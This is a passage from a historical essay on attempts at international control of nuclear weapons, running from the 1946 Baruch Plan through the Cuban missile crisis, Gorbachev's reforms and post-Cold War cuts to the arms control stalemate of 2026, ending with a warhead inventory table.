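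*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the formal steps, which came quickly. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to sponsor it. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the commission without a dissenting vote and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national armouries and to protect states that kept the rules. At Soviet insistence, the commission was accountable on security matters to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members could veto a decision.

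Acheson chaired the committee that prepared the American position. He turned for technical advice to a board led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the board's conclusions and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

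The board's difficulty was that countries mine the same ore, refine it in the same way and run similar plants whether they want uranium for electricity or for bombs. An inspector who finds such a plant therefore has to work out what its owners intend. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes the board's verdict that there was "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in a ban that relied on inspection and police methods alone.

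The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations. An international authority would own and run the mines, refineries and large reactors, and nations would keep only the work that could not lead to a bomb. This would make inspection much simpler, because any national plant of the forbidden kind would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. If a government seized an international plant on its own soil, the seizure would warn other countries.

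Oppenheimer saw international control as more than a means to security. In 1948 he wrote that he had thought control was possible only through "an intensive and working collaboration between peoples of many nationalities", which might break down barriers between states in one field and set a pattern for others. This was close to Fagley's idea that fellowship comes from striving together, and is about as near as any government came in these years to making that idea policy.

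### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and the scientists and officials who had written the report declined to work under him. Baruch kept the international authority but made two important changes.

The first change was to the timing of the transfer. The earlier report had envisaged the United States handing over its materials and know-how gradually, but according to Craig, Baruch announced that it would hand over nothing until a thorough inspection system was complete. The second change was that the Security Council would punish any state that made or held a bomb, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect itself.

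Baruch opened the commission's work on 14 June 1946 by telling delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", a line that gave the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) its title. But he did not expect fear alone to prevent the bomb's use. Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, cabled the speech home that day, and his cable, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* (1946), quotes Baruch as saying that terror "is not enough to inhibit the use of the Atomic Bomb" and reports that he saw the answer in the will of mankind. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief military adviser, had told Baruch privately that the only promising way to make people want to comply with a treaty was "through fear of punishment for its violation". He was describing how governments keep order at home, and he wanted a majority of the Security Council to have the same power over states.

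Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed that states first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and a committee would study how to check compliance. He rejected any weakening of the veto. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone knew how inspection would work. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans wanted agreement before reductions, while the Soviets wanted a ban before serious talks.

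In July Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The commission then asked its scientists whether control was technically possible. In October they reported that nothing in the available facts suggested it was impossible, so the obstacle was political. The Soviet member complained that the information was incomplete and accepted the report only conditionally.

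In the autumn the Soviet position moved a little, at least in public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov then warned the General Assembly that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side", and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies.

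On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report based largely on Baruch's plan, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The next day's *New York Herald Tribune*, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, predicted that Gromyko would oppose the report in the Security Council, where he could veto it. The Council failed to agree and sent the matter back to the commission.

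The talks went on for almost three more years with little result. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered a dozen amendments and a separate proposal. A former scientific adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), thought the proposal closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and opened their civilian plants to inspectors. The majority rejected the proposal. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and the Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports that summer. The General Assembly suspended the work in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

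### Why ninety-nine per cent was not enough

In January 1946, before Baruch was appointed, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, sent other departments a secret memorandum on the proposed commission. They argued that no inspection system could be wholly effective in a world of sovereign nations and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee".

The Joint Chiefs believed that a relatively small number of atomic bombs could kill millions of people and wreck a country's industry, so even slight cheating on a treaty might be decisive. By contrast, a country that hid one per cent of its tanks from a treaty limiting them would gain very little. Disarmament also makes cheating more rewarding, because a state with the only hidden bomb would face nobody who could retaliate in kind. A general on the UN's Military Staff Committee made this point to Baruch's team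 in August. The Joint Chiefs also compared atomic control with control of the drug trade, in which governments did their own policing under international supervision. That system had some success, but people all over the world could still buy narcotics.

The military planners went on to say that the surest protection would be a conviction, shared by all individuals and nations, that nobody should use atomic energy for weapons, but they thought this impossible under the existing world order. They saw the ultimate solution, "as yet apparently unattainable", as a world state to which all nations gave up enough sovereignty to secure the rule of law. The planners had no interest in world federation, and had reached Niebuhr's position by working through the problem of inspection. In the same memorandum they advised that the United States should not destroy its bombs.

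Washington was also cautious because a radio reporter had revealed in February 1946 that Soviet agents had been spying on the atomic project. The U.S. Army had also sent nearly seven million soldiers home by April, while Soviet troops stayed in central and eastern Europe. According to the Energy Department history published by OSTI, this imbalance was why Washington would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

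Moscow had equally good reasons to refuse. It would have had to admit foreign inspectors to a closed country while the Americans kept their arsenal. Most of the agency's staff would have come from the West, where the expertise was, and the December vote showed that majorities would side with the United States. In a later debate, recorded in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet side called the proposed agency "an international trust dominated by the United States". The *Christian Century*, an American liberal journal, conceded in 1948 that the suspicion was not mere paranoia, because without a veto Russia could be outvoted on whether to use atomic weapons against it.

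Craig adds that the Soviet Union already had a bomb project, and each government knew that the other knew it. Signing would have exposed Stalin at once to punishment he could not veto.

Each government was therefore afraid mainly of the other, as Fagley had said of their peoples. Measured against the four steps from fear to loyalty, both governments recognized the threat, at least in public declarations, but took very little joint action beyond setting up a commission. Neither side gave up anything it would otherwise have kept, and each refused the only form of shared authority the other would consider.

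### Whether the offer was sincere

Historians disagree about how serious Washington was about the plan. Craig thinks Truman had effectively given up on international control by the time Baruch spoke, and that Baruch's version let the United States blame Moscow for the failure. Omnilogy argues that Stimson and Acheson's approach might well have led to an agreement that checked the spread of nuclear weapons. Wu blames poor judgment by the Americans, who relied too heavily on a technical scheme and paid little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

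The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) records a private meeting that August between Baruch's team and senior officers, and it contains evidence for each view. John Hancock, Baruch's deputy, said they had "no intention whatever of compromising the basic principles of our plan". Admiral Turner pointed out that the public wrongly believed the United States had promised to destroy its bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted to make it obvious that Russia had had every chance to accept the plan, so that if it refused, the world and American scientists would support whatever Washington did next.

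But the same people spent much of the afternoon on how the plan would work. Groves thought the transition would take at least five years. They discussed who would certify that each stage was complete and where the large plants should go, and Turner was willing to open every American industrial plant to inspectors if other countries did the same. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another member of the team, refused even to discuss a fallback, because he thought people would suspect that the first plan had been a trick to prepare an atomic alliance against Russia. The officials would hardly have taken this much trouble over a pure sham. They probably would have carried out the plan if Moscow had accepted it, but they did not expect it to and were not willing to make concessions to improve the chances.

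Stalin's actions are a problem for the lost-chance argument. He began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, months before Washington had a plan for international control. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, saying, "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Gromyko's memory deserves some caution after so long, but it agrees with what Stalin did. A friendlier American offer might have improved the atmosphere, but the problem that the Joint Chiefs described would have remained even if both sides had been sincere.

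### The scientists, the polls and the federalists

Outside government, the hope looked far more promising. Eberhart (2020) recounts national surveys showing that by August 1946, 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, including some who had never heard of the United Nations.

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were now trying to frighten the public into supporting international control. Oppenheimer and William Higinbotham, a physicist who led the scientists' new federation, made their case to the War Advertising Council, the industry body that had run wartime publicity (Smithsonian Magazine, 2023). The scientists' best-known publication was *One World or None* (1946), a one-dollar paperback of essays by prominent scientists and writers, including Einstein and Niels Bohr, which sold 100,000 copies (Federation of American Scientists, 2007). Einstein was "convinced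 there is only one way out" (Teaching Social Studies, *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*), and his essay called for a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war.

Many Americans seemed to agree. Gallup found in 1946 that 54 per cent wanted the United Nations to have power over the armed forces of all nations, including their own. Yoder, in *The United World Federalists*, cites another Gallup question from that year, which found 52 per cent in favour of replacing national forces with an international police force and 24 per cent opposed. In 1948 the pollster Elmo Roper found 63 per cent in favour of turning the United Nations into a strong federation.

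Yet the public also wanted to keep the bomb. In May 1946, 61 per cent said the United States should go on making atomic bombs, and a later poll reported in Time put the figure at 70 per cent, even though fewer people than before thought developing the bomb had been a good idea. A person could consistently support a world authority and want bombs until it existed. But unlike support for the bomb, which required nothing of anyone, support for the authority would have meant giving up the bomb first or at least soon.

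The United World Federalists tried to turn this sentiment into policy. The organisation was formed in February 1947 from five groups with about 18,000 members in total, and by 1949 it had 45,000 members in 720 local chapters. Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina lawyer, persuaded sixteen state legislatures to ask Washington to support world federation. Connecticut's voters approved the idea in 1948 by 130,548 to 11,467. In June 1949, eight thousand people gathered in Madison Square Garden to support a resolution in Congress that would have made a world federation the aim of American foreign policy. Twenty-two senators and more than a hundred members of the House sponsored it, even though the movement wanted the country to give up part of its sovereignty.

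At its first assembly, United World Federalists explicitly dissociated itself from anyone who wanted to leave the Soviet Union out of a world federation. In 1950, patriotic societies told a Senate committee that the federalists were subversive, and state legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions supporting world federation. The organisation's president, Alan Cranston, replied that communists could not join. In June 1951, a year into the Korean War, the assembly endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union could not or would not take part, and by 1956 the organisation's platform included "Halting Communist Expansion". Its first president, Cord Meyer, whom Moscow radio had called the fig leaf of American imperialism, went to work for the CIA. Membership fell from about 40,000 in 1951 to 17,000 within five years.

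Yoder blames the federalists for losing their nerve. He thinks they should have defended their ideal against the nationalists, and that each retreat made the next one easier. That was surely part of it, but the timing also fits Fagley's account. The danger of atomic war grew sharply in September 1949, when Truman announced the Soviet test. A movement that drew its support from fear of atomic war should have gained members from the news, but it lost them. Americans now had a definite enemy with an atomic bomb, and a federation that included the enemy seemed to offer less protection than one that kept it out.

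### Burnham's empire

Others had drawn that conclusion while the American monopoly lasted. Clarence Streit, a journalist, campaigned for a union of the Atlantic democracies. Some members of Congress supported the idea, and it became the federalists' chief rival. Burnham went much further in 1947. He started from the same alarm as *One World or None*, believing one or two large atomic wars would probably destroy civilisation, and he agreed that a world government would be the best solution.

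He rejected it because he could not see how anyone would achieve it in time. Like Fagley, he thought that separate communities joined voluntarily only under an outside threat, which mankind as a whole did not face. He added that even communities with a shared culture and a common enemy often failed to unite, as the Greek cities had failed to do against Macedonia and Rome.

Burnham also thought that fear would make things worse if more than one state had the bomb. Each leader would know that the other could destroy him without warning and had the same fear of him, so the prudent course would be to strike first. Burnham concluded that one power must have all the bombs, and that only the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to be that power. He wanted Washington to hold the atomic monopoly and lead a federation of non-communist states, which he admitted was really an empire.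 Washington would win members with loans and trade and keep them with the threat of force.

Burnham's case relied on fear almost as much as Cousins's did. He expected much of mankind to accept American leadership because it was frightened enough to take any way out. Unlike Cousins, he named an enemy to fear, which made his programme easier to act on, though in a milder form. In April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty, promising to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The member governments kept their sovereignty, and they had a Soviet attack in mind.

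The Soviet test later that year ended the monopoly that Burnham's plan depended on. By his logic, one of the two powers should soon have struck the other. Truman responded in January 1950 by pressing ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

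## Nuclear danger and superpower relations from the Cuban missile crisis to 2026

By 1962 each superpower had hydrogen bombs and missiles that could reach the other's cities, and the dispute that defeated the Baruch Plan had grown into a standoff between two armed alliances. In mid-October an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, ninety miles from Florida. President John F. Kennedy put a naval blockade around the island while his commanders prepared to invade it, and for about a week the leaders who could order a nuclear war thought they might have to. The crisis was a good test of Cousins's claim that people would come to fear nuclear war more than each other.

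### What the leaders feared in October 1962

Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 22 October that he did not believe any sane man would deliberately start a war "which it is crystal clear no country could win". In a longer and more emotional letter on 26 October, Khrushchev wrote that he had been through two wars and knew that a war ends only after it has rolled through cities and villages. He compared himself and Kennedy to two men pulling on the ends of a knotted rope. The harder they pulled, the tighter the knot would get, until neither could untie it.

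Leaders write such letters partly to put pressure on each other, so what the two men did in private is better evidence. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, had urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev told him afterwards that this would have started a thermonuclear world war, and that Cuba would have burned first. Kennedy's secret tapes of meetings with his advisers show that he was more willing than most of them to trade away American missiles in Turkey. Both leaders, then, feared the war itself and disagreed with people on their own side about how much risk to run. Cousins would have expected this, but it is hard to explain with Fagley's account.

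The settlement was less encouraging. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the second promise had to stay secret. Sherif had thought that leaders cannot openly make friendly moves while their followers remain hostile, and President Kennedy evidently agreed.

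Khrushchev was also in a much weaker position. The United States had 25,540 warheads that year and the Soviet Union about 3,300, so he might have backed down out of prudence, without any concern for humanity. Soviet officials remembered the imbalance. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, told the American negotiator John McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to them again.

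After the crisis, Cousins carried messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and Pope John XXIII, and visited Khrushchev twice within six months. In *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972), Cousins recalled Khrushchev saying that of course he had been scared, that it would have been insane not to be, and that too few people were frightened enough of nuclear war. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a bold new offer to the Russians.

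### Treaties and warheads, 1963 to 1986

Kennedy made the offer on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to reconsider their own attitude to the Soviet Union and reminded them that both peoples "breathe the same air" and cherish their children's future. World peace, he said, required only that people live together in mutual tolerance, not that each man love his neighbour. Oppenheimer had made much the same point about enemies with a common interest. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev praised it to American diplomats.

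Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the missile crisis, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October had taken around twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, a long delay with ships approaching a blockade. The link let the two enemies explain themselves quickly, and they first used it in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

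In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout from the tests was turning up in milk, so everybody stood to gain. The negotiators had also wanted to ban underground tests, but these are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow would accept only two or three. The treaty left out underground tests and covered the other kinds, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. It succeeded because it avoided the dispute over inspection that had defeated the Baruch Plan, and it required no government to submit to anyone else's authority.

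The test ban treaty also did little to slow the arms race. The American Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the country keep up a vigorous programme of underground testing, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Kennedy thought a shared enemy, China, might bring the two governments closer than the shared danger had. During the talks, he told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to sound Khrushchev out on ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including Soviet action or Soviet acceptance of American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

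The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two superpowers largely drafted together, followed in 1968. It has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those that had them in 1967 commit under Article VI to pursue disarmament. International inspectors check the first promise, but nobody checks the second. The Soviet Union and the United States could thus agree on a strong common authority when it applied to other countries.

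Meanwhile the arsenals grew. The official American figures come from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP India.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 4,238 |
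| 1964 | 29,463 | 5,221 |

The Soviet stockpile grew by more than half in the two years after 1962, a period that included the hotline, the speech and the test ban. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and then shrank, partly because missiles were replacing bombers and older weapons were wearing out. The Soviet stockpile overtook it in the late 1970s. In 1972, the first agreement to limit strategic arms froze the number of long-range missiles. The Moscow Times' *Russia Overtakes US in Nuclear Warhead Deployment* puts the numbers at 1,710 American and 2,347 Soviet. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile.

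The world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, 24 years after the Cuban missile crisis. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) calculates that some 125,000 warheads had been built since 1945, 97 per cent of them by the two superpowers. The growth of the world total after the crisis is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of nuclear war was turning the superpowers into partners.

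Deterrence explains how fear could keep the peace for so long while changing so little else. Each side hides enough weapons in submarines and buried silos for some to survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker. Neither then gains by starting a war, provided each believes the other would retaliate. A government weakens that belief if it lets its forces age or seems reluctant to use them, so it keeps modernising and treats its rival's new missiles as a reason to hurry. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses the political theorist Thomas Doyle's terms to distinguish the "security against" an adversary that deterrence offers from the "security with" one that common security would offer. Because the fear protects people only while it is directed at a particular enemy, even a century of successful deterrence would give neither population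 a reason to trust the other. Nor has deterrence produced a common authority. As Craig points out, nuclear states hold back because they expect retaliation, and no institution above them could stop them.

### Gorbachev's new thinking

Fear of nuclear war surged again in the early 1980s. The Soviet army was fighting in Afghanistan, both alliances were putting new missiles into Europe, and in June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan, who had come to office promising to rearm, watched a preview of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". A few weeks later he noted that the Soviets seemed so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. Unusually for a Cold War leader,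 he was treating the enemy's fear as part of the danger.

The larger change came in Moscow. Soviet doctrine had long described peaceful coexistence as a form of class struggle, in which capitalist and socialist states would avoid war and compete by other means until socialism won. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, replaced this doctrine with what he called new thinking. The phrase echoed the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell told people of every country to learn to think in a new way.

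Gorbachev laid out the reasoning in his book *Perestroika* (1987). He accepted that classes and states had always pursued their own interests, and that Marxists were right to look for the class interest behind a policy. But he argued that weapons able to destroy everyone had set an objective limit to class conflict, because no class could gain from a war that nobody survived. For the first time, mankind had a real common interest in staying alive, which came before the interests of any class. It followed that no country could make itself safe by making another feel less safe. This was almost exactly the universalism that Herz had predicted in 1959.

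Soviet leaders took the new doctrine seriously enough to argue over it. The party's revised programme of 1986 dropped the old definition of coexistence. In August 1988 Yegor Ligachev, then the second most powerful man in the party, publicly insisted that international relations were class relations and that saying otherwise only confused people. He would have had little reason to object if the doctrine had been only propaganda for foreigners.

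Gorbachev and Reagan first met at Geneva in November 1985. They agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised not to seek military superiority. Two months later, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev accepted the idea of halving their long-range forces and removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. On the second afternoon they came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks broke down over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. Gorbachev wanted to confine research on it to the laboratory, because a shield would allow the side that had it to strike first. Reagan wanted the shield as insurance against cheating and offered to share it. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously when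 the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

Reagan and Gorbachev both said they wanted a world without nuclear weapons, but they ran into the Joint Chiefs' problem from 1946. Reagan saw his missile shield as insurance against cheating, while Gorbachev saw it as a means of attack. They failed even though it is hard to imagine conditions more favourable to trust, which is strong evidence against the idea that a sincere wish to avoid annihilation is enough. However, Reagan's attachment to a shield that nobody knew how to build was partly a matter of personality.

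In February 1987 Gorbachev gave way on a smaller question and stopped insisting that any deal on intermediate-range missiles must wait for one on Reagan's missile shield. In December the two men signed a treaty abolishing all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846. Soviet inspectors lived outside a missile plant in Utah and American ones outside a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals. Stalin had refused far less intrusive inspection. But inspection no longer had to be perfect, as it would have under Baruch's plan, because each side still had thousands of other warheads and would gain little by hiding a few missiles.

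Gorbachev's most far-reaching offers involved the United Nations. In a *Pravda* article of September 1987, he proposed that all states accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, starting with the permanent members of the Security Council. In December 1988 he told the General Assembly that the interests of all mankind must come first and that every people was free to choose its own system. He also announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Over the following year, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and he did not send the army to save them.

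The Soviet concessions of 1987 to 1989 deserve considerable weight. No great power since 1945 had given up so much that it would otherwise have kept, and Gorbachev justified the concessions by appealing to the survival of mankind. His proposal for the Court even amounted to an offer of shared authority, though a modest one, because it left the details for later agreement and the other permanent members did not take it up.

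### Invaders from space

Reagan suggested that a threat from outer space might unite the two countries. According to Gorbachev, Reagan took him aside at Geneva and asked whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev said it would, and Reagan said the same of America. Reagan told a version of the story to high-school students in Maryland two weeks later. In September 1987 he told the General Assembly that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if mankind faced an alien threat.

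The remark amused people, and some of Reagan's staff tried to keep it out of his speeches. It also illustrates Fagley's argument. Reagan thought mankind would unite against alien invaders because they would be an enemy, and he then asked whether war was not already an alien force among us. He was trying to turn a common danger into a common enemy with a metaphor. Gorbachev saw the weakness in this, and told a Moscow audience in February 1987 that he would not dispute the president's hypothesis, but that it was early to worry about such an invasion and more important to deal with the problems people already had in common.

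Nothing suggests that the figure of speech had much effect. Americans who opposed the missile treaty, including several senators in Reagan's own party, worried about what the Soviet Union would do in Europe once the missiles were gone, and they could not picture war in general as an opponent.

### Fear, scientists and a failing economy

The case that fear changed Soviet policy rests partly on research into nuclear winter. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze crops far from any battlefield. Vladimir Aleksandrov, a Soviet modeller who had worked with American scientists and used their computers, found something similar. This meant that an attack could be suicidal even if the other side never fired back. Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter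 had been a great stimulus to act.

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Radioactive dust crossed a dozen borders, and the Soviet government took days to admit what had happened. In a televised address in May, Gorbachev said the accident was another warning that the nuclear age demanded new political thinking. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, later recalled that it made nuclear danger tangible to Soviet people, for whom it had been abstract. His account fits Anders's argument that people cannot fear what they cannot picture. That September the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to let foreign inspectors check military exercises on its territory. But Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident, so Chernobyl may have strengthened his policy but did not start it.

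Soviet and Western scientists who met one another supplied many of the ideas. Physicists from both sides had been talking since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the Einstein-Russell manifesto. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, sat on the commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme that published *Common Security* in 1982. In the summer of 1986, American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan at the invitation of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that such contacts influenced Soviet decisions. One of the scientists' most useful contributions was persuading Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures would defeat Reagan's missile shield. This made him less afraid of the Americans, which helped bring about the missile treaty at least as much as any new fear of war did.

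Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give the rival explanation in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). Soviet growth had been slowing since the early 1970s, and by most Western estimates the armed forces took at least 15 per cent of the economy, more than twice the American share. The country was cut off from the international companies that were producing the best technology, and the price of oil, its main export, collapsed in 1986. On this view, Gorbachev withdrew from a contest his country could no longer afford and used new thinking to justify the withdrawal. His remarks to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, a week before Reykjavik support this explanation. He said that without compromise the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it was bound to lose, because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

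A comparison with China suggests that economic decline alone cannot explain the change in Soviet policy. Deng Xiaoping, who also needed to spend less on soldiers and more on growth, announced in 1985 that China would cut its army by a million men. He did so without declaring that mankind's interests came before those of socialism, and in 1989 he sent the army against protesters in Beijing. A poor Soviet Union could have cut its tank divisions, kept its doctrine and held on to Eastern Europe for some years. Nuclear missiles were a fairly small part of the Soviet military budget, so the 1987 treaty saved little money.

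Fear of nuclear war alone cannot explain why Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev, because that fear had stayed much the same for twenty-five years. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Khrushchev in 1962, and his successors responded by building tens of thousands of warheads. Most likely, economic decline made Gorbachev look for a way out of the contest with the United States, and his belief that nobody could win a nuclear war convinced him that leaving it was safe. If invading the Soviet Union was suicidal, the country no longer needed a belt of obedient states to protect it. Deterrence may have contributed as much to Gorbachev's "new thinking" as concern for humanity did. It also mattered who held office, since none of his main rivals for the leadership in 1985 had shown any interest in such ideas.

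### The cuts after the Cold War

Most nuclear disarmament took place after people had become less afraid of nuclear war. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues note in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025) that officials often credit recent treaties for the fall from a peak of 70,300 warheads, although the great majority of it happened in the 1990s. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced, without a treaty or inspectors, that they would withdraw most of their short-range weapons. The American stockpile fell by more than two thousand warheads between 1992 and 1993. For twenty years, American power stations ran partly on uranium from dismantled Russian bombs.

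Morgenthau had expected that statesmen would have to ease tensions before a wider loyalty could grow. Tensions did ease, but no wider loyalty followed. NATO took in Moscow's former allies, the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Washington accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty and withdrew from it in 2019. A nuclear war would have been about as terrible in 2019 as in 1989, and only the two governments' views of each other had changed much.

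### What lasted until 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) observed that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. It also mentioned a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

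Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), which covers the first six months without the treaty, Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, and no dialogue was under way by August. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026). China refuses to join Russia and the United States in an agreement because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Each of the three governments has a coherent reason for its position, so no agreement has replaced New START.

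On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and signed a short declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In its last point they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed this view in the same week of 1985. But the leaders gave no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin remarked that nobody would be forced to comply. In the point before the nuclear one, the leaders stressed the principle of state consent and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. They thus agreed that a nuclear war would be a disaster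 for everyone while defending their right not to answer to a common authority.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its last three review conferences have ended without a joint document. The most recent brought diplomats from 130 states to New York for four weeks in the spring of 2026 and ended on 22 May. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the final deadlock to one sentence, saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the conference president then asked for an agreement only on improving the way members review the treaty, but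 Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well.

The five official nuclear powers accused each other of building up their arsenals, and the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. Yet Flatoff and Kimball found that the five worked together to remove commitments to specific steps toward disarmament from successive drafts. The other members stopped an American attempt to cut the text's support for a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the president eventually withdrew the whole text.

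At the start of 2026, nine countries together had about 12,187 nuclear warheads. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
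| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

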